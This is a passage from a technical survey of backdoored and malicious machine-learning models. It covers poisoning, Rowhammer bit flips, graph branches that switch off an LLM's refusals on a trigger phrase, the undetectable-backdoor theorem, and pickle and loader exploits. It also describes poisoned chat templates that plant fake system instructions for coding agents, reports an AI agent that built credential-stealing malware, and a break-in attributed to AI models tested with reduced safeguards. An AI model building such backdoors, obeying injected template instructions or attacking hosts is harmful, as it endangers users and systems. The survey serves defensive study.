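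A product that asks a language model for a verdict on an email couldn't get one if a trigger made the model output gibberish. If the product delivers emails that it can't assess, an attacker could use the trigger to get an email delivered.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the attack succeeded, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

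The models in the study differ greatly from a commercial product. When the researchers continued training on clean data, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened. They did not test whether a backdoor from the main training run survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. They also tested only simple behaviours, and a backdoor that made a model misjudge one kind of email might need more documents.

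### Altered parameters

An attacker who can write to a model's stored parameters can change its decisions without influencing its training. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) illustrate this in *TamperNN* with a small network that separates two groups of coloured dots. When they subtracted 0.1 from the weights in its first layer only, the boundary moved and the network put some of the dots on the wrong side.

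The same change turns the invented scanner's weights of 2, 1 and −0.5 into 1.9, 0.9 and −0.6. The original malicious file's z falls from 4 to 3.6, so the scanner still blocks it. But for a packed file with two suspicious calls and one familiar string, z falls from 2.5 to 2.1 and the score from 0.924 to 0.891. That is just below the threshold of 0.9, so the scanner releases the file. A crude change like this changes decisions on inputs near the boundary, and the attacker can't choose which ones.

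A more careful attacker retrains the stored model to respond to a trigger. Le Merrer and Trédan describe a face-recognition network that other researchers altered this way. The change lowered the network's average accuracy on the original test data by 2.35%.

Attackers may be able to change a model's parameters without write permission by exploiting Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. Main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge and refreshes it many times a second. If a program reads one row of memory cells rapidly enough, charge leaks from the rows beside it, and some of their bits flip before the next refresh.

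Flipping one bit of a stored weight can greatly change its value. Many models store each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 that is multiplied by a scaling factor. Flipping the top bit of a weight stored as 5 turns it into −123. In the 32-bit format that other models use, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Among early designs for backdoors made by flipping bits, one needed 84 flips in a small image network and another needed 12. OneFlip, a 2025 attack, needs only one on some models.

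In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that these designs are unreliable on real hardware. Only a small fraction of memory cells are vulnerable (0.05% in an earlier study they cite), and their locations differ from chip to chip, so the one bit an attacker needs may not be in a cell that flips. Hammering also flips nearby bits, which can ruin the backdoor or the model.

Their own attack first records which bits flip on the chip, then searches for a placement of the model in memory where all the flips together create the backdoor and clean accuracy stays above a set minimum. On three memory chips, it achieved success rates close to 90% with clean accuracy above 83%. Unaltered networks of the kinds they used usually score above 90% on the same set of small photographs, so an owner who retested the running model would probably notice the loss.

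*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended the method to computers whose graphics and main processors share memory. Across six combinations of network and number format, the attack success rate averaged 88.9% and clean accuracy 86.3%.

Both attacks need a program running on the victim's machine, knowledge of the model, and time to study the memory chip beforehand. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can pause the victim's program twice while it loads the model. On Linux, that normally requires administrator rights or the same user account as the victim's program, so this attacker already has more access than a stranger renting space on the same server. The attacker gains secrecy, because the model file on disk doesn't change and a check of the file passes. A reboot should remove the evidence along with the backdoor.

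### An extra branch in the graph

A model file often contains a computational graph as well as parameters. Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024), in *ShadowLogic*, showed that an attacker can edit the graph and leave the parameters alone. The authors work at HiddenLayer, a company that sells a scanner for such tampering. In their simplest example, they added a branch to an image classifier that checks the picture for a patch of pure red. The altered model computes

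output = f(θ, x) + b(x) · c

where b(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and c is a constant large enough to outweigh the normal result. Without the trigger, the second term is zero and the output is exactly what it was before. With the trigger, the model labels a German shepherd as a tench, which is a kind of fish. This resembles the −10 weight in the invented scanner, except that the branch can look for anything in the input and doesn't depend on the features the model already uses.

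The trigger can also be something in the scene. Researchers at HiddenLayer altered an object detector of a type common in smart cameras so that it stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was also in view.

The attacker must be able to edit the model file, but doesn't need training data or computing power for training. In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) asked ChatGPT to write the trigger check for a small network, and the result worked on every triggered image they tested.

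*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) later applied the method to two small open language models that refuse harmful requests, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers compared the models' internal values on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and found a direction in those values that separates the two kinds of prompt. The added branch checks for a trigger phrase. If the phrase appears, the branch shifts the internal values along that direction so that the model stops refusing.

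On a standard set of harmful prompts, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2. The altered models took about 1.2% longer to respond. Schulz and colleagues report that ordinary answers were "visually indistinguishable" from the originals, but visual comparison is a weaker check than a benchmark score. In a product, such a backdoor would turn off the model's refusals for anyone who knew the phrase.

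#### Why fine-tuning may not remove it

Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters, θ. The branch in the image example has no parameters to adjust, because it compares pixels with fixed values and adds a fixed constant. Ring and Divyanshu tested this on a network that decides whether a photograph contains a person. They compared the branch with a conventional backdoor, created by fine-tuning the network on mislabelled images. The trigger was meant to make the network miss the person.

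| Network | Clean accuracy | Person missed when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| With added branch | 76.77% | 100% |
| With added branch, after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| With conventional backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| With conventional backdoor, after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

Ring and Divyanshu say that fine-tuning more than halved the effect of the conventional backdoor. Their figures suggest that it removed the backdoor completely, since the original network also missed the person in about 36% of triggered images. The comparison makes the branch look slightly better than it should, because the conventional backdoor was weak to begin with and lowered accuracy by nine points.

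The claim that these backdoors survive fine-tuning therefore rests on tests of one small image network by a company with a product to sell. Schulz and colleagues didn't test the claim on their language models, but call it plausible. The branch would presumably survive fine-tuning in a language model too, but it works by shifting the model's internal values in a direction measured before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes what those values represent, the shift may have less effect. A user can also remove the backdoor by accident, by copying only the parameters into a clean description of the network.

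### Replacing the model on its way to the product

The attacker still has to get the altered model into the product. They can publish it on a model hub, a public site from which developers download trained models, or take over a trusted publisher's account, the vendor's update server, or the device that stores the model. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify tampering with a download as a supply-chain attack and say that, unlike poisoning, it violates access controls.

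The replacement can have any parameters and any graph, provided the product can load it. The file name, version number and output format can stay the same, and the rest of the product keeps working. The replacement's success rate depends on which of the previous methods the attacker used to produce it. As with other changes to a stored model, the number of victims depends on whether the attacker swaps the model on one device or at the vendor.

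Users rely on models from strangers. Gu and colleagues examined how people obtained models from the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection at the time, and concluded that an attacker could often have substituted a backdoored model. Schulz and colleagues report that ONNX, a common format for deployed models, has no built-in check that would reveal an edited graph. Files in some other formats can run code when a program loads them, and that code can rewrite the model.

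### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a buyer can't always detect a backdoor by inspecting a model before using it. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

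"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper proves two main results, which differ in what someone inspecting the model can see.

One backdoor is designed for an inspector who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of the secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the backdoor overrides the model's answer. An inspector without the key can't find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This works for any training method, assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy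 to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

In the other result, the inspector sees everything, including the parameters and the training data. It covers a simpler kind of model, called random Fourier features, which classifies by the sign of

Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but hides the secret key. Adding the key to an input shifts the value inside the brackets by about one half for every i. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term changes sign, and so does the decision. An inspector who could recognise the rigged numbers could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden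 layer, based on a different assumption.

The theorem is that some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently if its assumptions hold, though it is sometimes taken to mean that no backdoor can be detected. The stronger result covers two simple kinds of model, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor can survive the further training that modern networks go through. Anyone who sees both the original and the changed input can also obtain this backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. The signature backdoor works on any model, but they make no attempt to hide it from someone who reads the model's internals.

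A buyer may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input removes the effect of small changes, but the buyer has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Another defence is to have the trainer prove that the training ran correctly, including the choice of random numbers. For the loan model, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself.

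### What detection can and can't do

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who installs a backdoor only by labelling training examples cannot use a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. Most published attacks on language models install backdoors this way. The training process has to learn from the labels which inputs are triggers, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same process and learn the same rule. If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and reacts to 1% of ordinary inputs, the defender's copy will have the same error rates.

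In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that was effective for the attacker. This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, whose backdoors enter through the random numbers or the structure of the model. The result helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier attack. Kaneko says it concerns reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor.

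A defender who has a trustworthy copy of the original can simply compare the two files. Where the model sits inside a device or behind an online service, Le Merrer and Trédan suggest sending it queries called markers, which they choose because small changes to the model are likely to change the answers. If each marker has a probability p of revealing a change, independently of the others, the chance that s markers reveal it is

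1 − (1 − p)ˢ

If p is the chance that the alteration changes a marker's answer, the owner needs seven markers for a 99% chance of detection when p is 0.5, and 459 when p is 0.01. There are no false alarms as long as the honest model always gives the same answer to the same query. But a branch that acts only on a trigger leaves every other answer unchanged, so p is zero for any marker without the trigger, and no number of such markers will detect the branch.

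Which check works therefore depends on what the attacker changed.

| What the attacker changed | Accuracy test on ordinary inputs | Comparing parameters with the vendor's original | Comparing the whole file with the vendor's original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's training data | Usually misses it | Misses it, because the original has the backdoor too | Misses it, for the same reason |
| Parameters in the stored file | May miss it | Finds it | Finds it |
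| Bits in memory | May show a drop | Misses it unless the check reads the running copy | Misses it |
| The graph in the stored file | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

Without a trusted original, the defender has only the suspect model to examine, and there is much less evidence that this works. Ring and Divyanshu show HiddenLayer's scanner finding the added branch in their own backdoored network. This is one detection, by the company that planted the backdoor, so it does not establish how often the scanner misses backdoors or raises false alarms. A buyer would need both rates, measured on models that the scanner's developers had not seen, to know how far to trust a clean result.

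### Cases outside the laboratory

Nearly everything described here comes from experiments. The clearest real case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, Tay learned partly from its past conversations, so hostile users with ordinary accounts were able to taint its later ones. This attack was poisoning, but it involved no trigger, and everyone could see the result.

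Wickens and colleagues say that attackers have used model files to deliver malicious code, including code that gives them remote control of a victim's computer. That code attacks the computer rather than the model's decisions, and Wickens and colleagues name no case of a graph backdoor in real use. Souly and colleagues say they didn't demonstrate a complete attack on a model that had gone through realistic later training. Both Rowhammer teams attacked machines they had set up themselves.

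The lack of known cases is weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because the victim of a good backdoor has no reason to look for one. But attackers have easier options. Skylight got most of its malware samples past Cylance's model by adding text to the files, without access to the vendor's training data or servers.

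## Model files that run code when they are loaded

Some model files contain instructions that a program carries out when it loads the file. An attacker who writes those instructions can use the program's access to steal passwords or data, and can also rewrite the model. A backdoor in the model itself can change only the answers that the product gets from it.

### From a download to a working model

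A published model is usually a folder of files. The largest holds the parameters. A configuration file gives the type of network and its dimensions, and some formats store the whole computational graph. A language model also comes with a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and turns them into numbers, and a chat template, which arranges instructions and messages in the layout the model expects. If the network has an unusual design, the folder may include Python code that defines it.

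Transformers is a library for language models from Hugging Face, which also runs one of the most popular model hubs. It loads all of this with a single command, in roughly these steps:

1. It downloads the configuration and works out which type of network to build.
2. It builds the network from its own code, or from Python code in the model's folder if the configuration asks for this and the user has allowed it.
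3. It reads the parameters from the weights file and copies them into the network.
4. It loads the tokenizer and the chat template, which later process each conversation.

Attackers or researchers have found a way to abuse the configuration, the Python code, the weights file and the chat template.

### Instructions in a pickle file

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving program objects, and developers have long used it for models. Rebuilding the objects from the file is called deserialization. A pickle file contains a series of small instructions for rebuilding the saved object, rather than a direct description of it. A part of Python called the pickle virtual machine carries out these instructions one after another.

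Most of these instructions restore a number or a piece of text. But Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so an instruction can also name a function and supply its arguments. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands. The commands then run while the file is loading, before the user runs the model.

Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that, when loaded, ran code that opened a connection through which someone could control the computer remotely. Hugging Face scans pickle files with a tool called Picklescan, which missed both models. ReversingLabs, which found them, said the files' unusual compression was one likely reason.

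The files were also deliberately broken. Python carries out pickle instructions as it reads them, so a harmful instruction near the start takes effect even if the rest of the file is invalid. Picklescan reported an error at the broken part and failed to report the dangerous function before it. Screenshots suggest the models were online for more than eight months. The models didn't imitate any popular model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a campaign.

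### Rewriting the model in memory

Most malicious pickle files attack the computer that loads them. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits published Sleepy Pickle, a technique that attacks the model instead. The company's *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* explains why an attacker might prefer this. Code from a pickle file runs in an environment unfamiliar to the attacker, where a firewall or a restricted account may stop it from stealing anything. But the model is already in the program's memory, and its answers reach users through the product's normal interface.

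The attacker's code can overwrite some of the model's parameters or replace the function that produces its answers. Trail of Bits tested the parameter method on GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, using a version of a published technique for editing single facts. The altered model generated the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. Few parameters had to change, so the extra instructions can add less than 0.1% to the file's size. The code also checked the computer's time zone before acting, which would let an attacker target one region.

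In another demonstration, the replacement function recorded what users submitted and returned all of it when someone entered a secret word. A third added malicious links to summaries of web pages. A malware scanner that loads its model from a pickle file would have the same weakness. The attacker's function could return a score of 0.002 for any file with a chosen mark and pass every other file to the real model, without changing the model's weights.

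The pickle file that carries the attack's instructions has to reach the machine, so a defender could find them by comparing the whole file, and not only the stored parameters, with a trusted original. The defender would also have to check every other pickle file the program loads, since any of them can alter a model in the same program. Trail of Bits says the attack leaves no trace on the disk and that a static comparison can't detect the changes, but this applies to the altered model, which exists only in memory, and not to the pickle file.

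### Formats presented as safe

Developers have responded with formats and settings that are supposed to prevent this. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, 2025) tested how well these protections work in five widely used frameworks, or libraries for building and training models. Each framework has at least one way of saving models that allows any code to run when someone loads or uses them, and at least one more restricted way.

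| Framework | Can run any code by design | More restricted option |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | Safe mode off, or the older HDF5 format | Safe mode on, or weights only |
| TensorFlow | SavedModel | Training checkpoints |
| PyTorch | Full pickle | Weights only |
| scikit-learn | Pickle and its relatives | Skops or ONNX |
| XGBoost | Pickle, which keeps the training settings | JSON |

If a model file stores only weights, the user has to get the code that defines the network from somewhere else, and the risk returns if that source is untrustworthy. Keras's safe mode and Skops, a library for scikit-learn models, were presented as safe ways to restore a complete model. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and their documentation described this as more secure than pickle.

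The researchers read the code of both and found six new flaws that each let a crafted model run any command during loading. In Keras, the JSON file names the network's layers, and the loader turns each name into a Python object. The loader barely checked the object's type, so a file could name a function that runs commands and Keras would accept it as a layer.

Keras fixed this by allowing names only from a short list of trusted modules, most of them its own. The researchers got around the fix with a file that used two of Keras's own functions from those modules, one to switch safe mode off and another to load a second model with safe mode off.

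A third Keras flaw was easier to exploit. When a user loaded a file in the older HDF5 format with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting without a warning. The Keras developers fixed this, although Google's security team had at first declined to treat it as a flaw, saying it would no longer regard safe mode as a security boundary.

Skops lists the types of object in a file that it doesn't already trust and asks the user to approve them. One exploit started from an object the user had approved and followed its attributes to Python's internal functions. In another, Skops checked a full two-part name but used only the second part to choose which function to run, so an attacker could put something harmless in the first. The last flaw was in a tool that writes descriptions of models. If a file wasn't a proper Skops archive, the tool silently loaded it as a pickle.

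Four of the six flaws were therefore in the conversion from JSON to working objects, and two were in older formats that the protections didn't cover. Although JSON can't run code, a loader that builds whatever the JSON describes can. The developers have fixed all six flaws, but the fixes protect only users who install them, and Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer releases.

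### Scanners and the "Safe" label

A hub can also check files before anyone downloads them. Of the five hubs in the study, only Hugging Face documents any scanning. Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub rely on standard formats or on isolated online notebooks. PyTorch Hub runs Python code from GitHub pages without checking it.

Several weeks after the flaws became public, and with Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their exploits to its hub along with some files for comparison. Some of these comparison files contained a Lambda layer, a Keras layer that holds custom Python code. Picklescan and ClamAV, a general antivirus scanner, flagged none of the files. The two scanners built for models, from Protect AI and JFrog, gave mixed results.

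| Uploaded file | Harmful? | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, command named as a layer | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, safe mode switched off | Yes | Suspicious | Never finished | None |
| Keras, older format | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, internal functions | Yes | No issue | "Not a model" | Safe |
| Skops, misleading name | Yes | No issue | "Not a model" | Safe |
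| Pickle with a Skops file name | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, malicious Lambda layer | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The hub displays the most severe verdict from any scanner, so one scanner can catch what another misses. But no scanner supported the Skops format, and the hub labelled both Skops exploits "Safe" even though no scanner had examined them properly. Picklescan missed the disguised pickle because it relied on the file extension. When the researchers gave the same file a usual pickle extension, Picklescan flagged it.

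The hub also gave an "Unsafe" label to a layer that did nothing. Users who see many false warnings may start to ignore them. The researchers tested only a handful of files, which they wrote themselves, so the results show which kinds of attack the scanners missed but not how often they miss malicious models in general.

### What practitioners expected

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with models, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 62 who answered, 53 had loaded or shared models. Each saw short pieces of loading code and rated how comfortable they would be running them.

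With Keras's safe mode off, 44 of the 53 people (83%) worried that the model might run code on their computer. With safe mode on, eight (15%) did. Four of those eight were cybersecurity specialists, so only four of the 44 people from other fields were still worried. Average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10. Safe mode does block the simplest attack, but at the time it protected people much less than they believed.

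The PyTorch answers are more troubling, because only 28 of the 53 participants worried about full pickle loading, which can run any code by design. With the restricted setting, 13 worried. The researchers suggest that names affect how safe people feel, and "safe mode" does hint at a danger in turning it off, while "weights only" doesn't. Of the 53, 39 said that a hub with scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable. These figures are only indicative, because the sample is small and the researchers recruited it through social media and their own contacts.

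### Code that runs without permission

Hugging Face's Transformers library and Diffusers, its library for image, video and audio models, are designed to run Python code from a model's folder only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. In 2026, researchers published ways to bypass this restriction in both libraries.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces the Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-4372, to the way the library handled the configuration file. The library copied nearly every entry in that file into its own settings, including private ones meant for internal use. One private setting determines which code computes attention, the calculation in which a language model relates each token to the others. If its value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, the library downloaded Python code from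 that repository and ran it. The developers had protected only the public version of this setting.

The model then loaded normally, with no warning. The attack worked only if the user had also installed the optional kernels package, which speeds up models on graphics processors. Pluto Security says the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to a particular release, so its narrower range is probably right.

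Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix. That figure greatly overstates the exposure, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Download counts also overstate the number of computers involved, since automated systems often install the same package repeatedly. Pluto Security replies, plausibly, that the people who install kernels tend to run valuable systems. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23% of weekly downloads were still of vulnerable versions.

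#### The gap between check and use

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes the flaws in Diffusers, which loaded models in two stages. The library first downloaded the files and checked whether the model included its own code to run. It then read the downloaded files again, decided which code to use and ran it. The library checked permission only in the first stage, so an attacker could bypass the check by getting the second stage to run code that the first had missed.

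One way around the check depended on a file name. If the user didn't ask for any custom code, the second stage turned the empty value into the word "None" and looked for a Python file with that name. The first stage didn't look for this file, so a model folder that contained one would pass the check, and the library would then run the file. An attacker could write the file so that the model still worked.

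Another way took advantage of the library fetching the configuration in one request and the rest of the folder in another, about 0.3 seconds later in the researchers' tests. Unless the user had asked for a fixed version, each request fetched the latest version. If the attacker swapped in a malicious version between the two requests, the library checked the old configuration but ran the new code.

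An attacker can't aim this at a particular user, but can try it repeatedly on a popular model. If n people a day download the model for the first time, spread evenly over the day, each swap catches on average

0.3 × n / 86,400

of them, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With 1,000 downloads a day, the attacker would need about 288 swaps per victim, and with 100,000 about three. Each swap also carries a risk of discovery, because anyone who starts a download while the malicious version is up sees a message asking for permission to run its code.

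Another researcher reported three more variants. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository with custom code from another, and the library searched for that code in the wrong list of files. In the other two, the user loaded a model already on the computer, so the library skipped the download stage and its check. Version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, moved the check to the point where the code runs, which closed all five routes. OffSeq's record of the timing flaw, *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), lists no known exploitation in its data from 27 November.

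Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers that affects users who do give permission. The library could fetch a newer version of the code than the one the user had reviewed, print a warning, and run it anyway. Requesting a specific version of the model prevents this.

Malicious datasets can also run code on the systems that process them. Zaban and Shani report that in July 2026 one ran code inside Hugging Face's processing system, and the intruder then collected credentials and reached several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the break-in to its own models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. An intruder who changed a public model could reach every user who downloaded it, but Hugging Face found no evidence that this had happened.

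### Campaigns on Hugging Face

Attackers don't need a flaw in the library that loads a model if they can persuade people to run a malicious program. In May 2026, someone published a copy of Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had released weeks earlier. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reused OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a script, which installed a password stealer on Windows computers. Loading the weights wouldn't have installed the password stealer.

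The copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the copy, 657 had names that followed an auto-generated pattern. The download count is better evidence that attackers can manipulate the hub's rankings than of how far even a clumsy attack can spread, though Pluto Security cites it as proof of the latter.

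According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), in a November case JFrog found a fake version of the language model Llama 3.2 whose files contained a program that steals credentials. JFrog is highly confident that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, directed by an unidentified person, built, uploaded and tested it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys.

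The fake model was built to run code in three ways. Its configuration pointed to Python code that ran if the user had given permission, its weights files were malicious pickles, and its chat template was designed to break out of the software that processes templates. By default, recent versions of PyTorch load only weights, which blocks these pickles. Transformers blocks the template attack, but some servers don't because they process templates without the same restrictions.

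Restricted pickle loading stopped these ordinary pickles, which is weak evidence against Trail of Bits' view that it is ineffective. A more determined attacker might still get past it.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, so there was no pickle to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data from real victims.

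#### Poisoned chat templates

Three days after JFrog's report, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported the results of a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts. All five were in GGUF, a common format for running language models on personal computers. A GGUF file stores the weights and the chat template together.

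A chat template is a small program that combines the conversation with any fixed instructions before each reply and passes the result to the model. The software that runs GGUF files usually prevents templates from reaching the operating system directly. But a template can still add text that the user never sees, so a poisoned one would work like a prompt injection present in every conversation. In a product that uses a language model to judge emails, for example, it could add an instruction to approve every message from a certain sender.

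Two of the models had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights. A GGUF file begins with a table that gives the position of each block of weights, and the software reads only those positions, so the models worked normally. On 26 November the attacker changed both templates to make the models begin each answer with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, confirms that chatting with the model did not by itself infect the computer.

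The other three models targeted coding agents that can run commands. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. An agent that runs commands without asking the user for approval could carry this out. Nobody has been able to establish what the script did.

Düzgün reports 2,428 downloads of the five models as of 27 November. The title calls these victims, but Düzgün explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. The number of infected computers may be much lower. Anyone who downloaded one of the two trojan files before 26 November and didn't update it has the program on disk but never saw the command. The press reports take their figures from Düzgün, so they aren't independent confirmation.

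Reports also differ on whether the models are still available. Düzgün described them as online on 27 November, and the ixbt.com report two days later doesn't mention a removal. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, published by the Hong Kong outlet HK01, 黃 (2026) reports that Hugging Face had removed all five by 29 November, when downloads stood at 2,807. The accounts are compatible if the removal happened between those two dates, but the only source for the removal is one news report.

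### How many malicious models there are

Five models out of 3.27 million is about one in 655,000. Protect AI's total is much higher. Digregorio and colleagues report that by April 2025 its scanner had covered 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. If each model is one repository, that is about one in 27.

The two counts measure different things. Protect AI counts anything that could run code or looks suspicious, and in the Politecnico di Milano tests its scanner flagged a harmless Lambda layer. Düzgün counts models with evidence of an actual attack, and all five are in one format. His scanning tool looks for poisoned templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so it could easily have missed a malicious pickle. The scan was also run on a single day, two days after Hugging Face had disabled JFrog's 13 repositories.

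Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier monitoring that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months, an estimate between these extremes. Known attacks therefore seem rare compared with the number of models, while files that could run code are common. Neither total includes attacks that the scanners can't recognise, such as the two Skops exploits.

### What tensor-only formats prevent

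The safetensors format stores only tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's parameters. The file contains no instructions for rebuilding objects, so loading it doesn't call functions named in the file. Düzgün adds that the loader rejects any file whose tensors don't fill it exactly, which stops an attacker from appending a program. Trail of Bits recommends the format as a safer alternative to pickle. Digregorio and colleagues left safetensors for future work, so their study doesn't show whether its loader has flaws.

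The format protects one file, and an attacker can use the others in the folder.

| Attack | Would safetensors weights stop it? |
|---|---|
| Instructions in a pickled weights file | Yes |
| Program attached after the weights | Yes |
| Configuration that makes the library fetch code | No |
| Python file in the model's folder | No |
| Poisoned chat template | No, because the template is in a separate file |
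| Script that the description tells users to run | No |
| Backdoor in the parameters | No |

An attacker can also hide malware in a model's weights. Düzgün cites a 2021 method called EvilModel, which wrote a program into their least significant bits. The format can't prevent this, because the altered weights are still valid numbers. But loading the weights doesn't run the hidden program, so the attacker needs something else to extract and start it, such as the command that the poisoned GGUF models printed.

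ONNX files can store a model's graph as well as its weights, and they limit the graph to a fixed set of mathematical operations. Digregorio and colleagues consider it unlikely that such a file could run arbitrary code, although the format suits finished models better than models still in training. HiddenLayer's edited graphs used only permitted operations, so a model can contain a backdoor even if its file can't run arbitrary code.

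## Security assumptions that fail when a model is treated as data

When Digregorio and colleagues reported flaws in Keras in 2025, Google's security team replied that a truly safe mode wasn't really possible in Python. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code," the team wrote. The opposing view is that a model's parameters are inert numbers and only the software that loads them runs as code. NVIDIA's position is close to this. It argues that the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load models.

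Both sides are right, but about different things. Google's team was discussing Keras files, and a malicious one can take over the computer. A file that holds only tensors can't do that, but its numbers still determine what the product decides. In the invented scanner, changing the constant from −1 to −3 released a malicious file without adding any instructions. A firewall's list of blocked addresses is also only data, but companies still restrict who can edit it.

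Running an untrusted model in an isolated environment can stop code in its file from attacking the rest of the computer. But a backdoored malware-detection model can still give a malicious file a low score, such as 0.002, and the product will act on that score.

### Data is passive

People open photographs from strangers because the program that displays a photograph doesn't treat its contents as commands. Some model formats work the same way. JSON files from XGBoost, a library for building decision trees, contain no executable code because the library itself supplies the code for the model's structure.

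TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a computational graph, and TensorFlow's developers warn that loading one from an untrusted source is insecure. Digregorio and colleagues cite TensorAbuse, an attack by Zhu and others that uses TensorFlow's legitimate functions to read files and send network messages. The attack runs during inference, so a check that monitors only model loading would miss it. In general, attackers can do more with a more expressive format, whether the file is JSON or pickle.

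A restricted format can therefore protect the computer from a malicious model file, but no format can stop the file from affecting the product's decisions, because a model that couldn't affect them would be useless.

### Scanning a file shows what it will do

Antivirus scanners find malicious programs by searching for known instructions, and the same approach finds dangerous function names in pickle files. A model's parameters contain no instructions to search for. Software can read a weight of −10, but whether that weight is a backdoor or something the model properly learned depends on what the feature means, so a scanner can't check it against a list of bad values. If its assumptions hold, the theorem on undetectable backdoors shows that no efficient test exists for some models.

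Digregorio and colleagues recommend treating hub scanners as a first line of defence, like signature-based antivirus, and suggest adding behavioural analysis, which means running the model and observing it. This could catch a model that reads files it has no reason to read, but it would catch a backdoor only if one of the trial inputs contained the trigger. A scan is still worth running because it can find known malicious code, but a clean result is weak evidence about the model's decisions.

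### A valid signature vouches for behaviour

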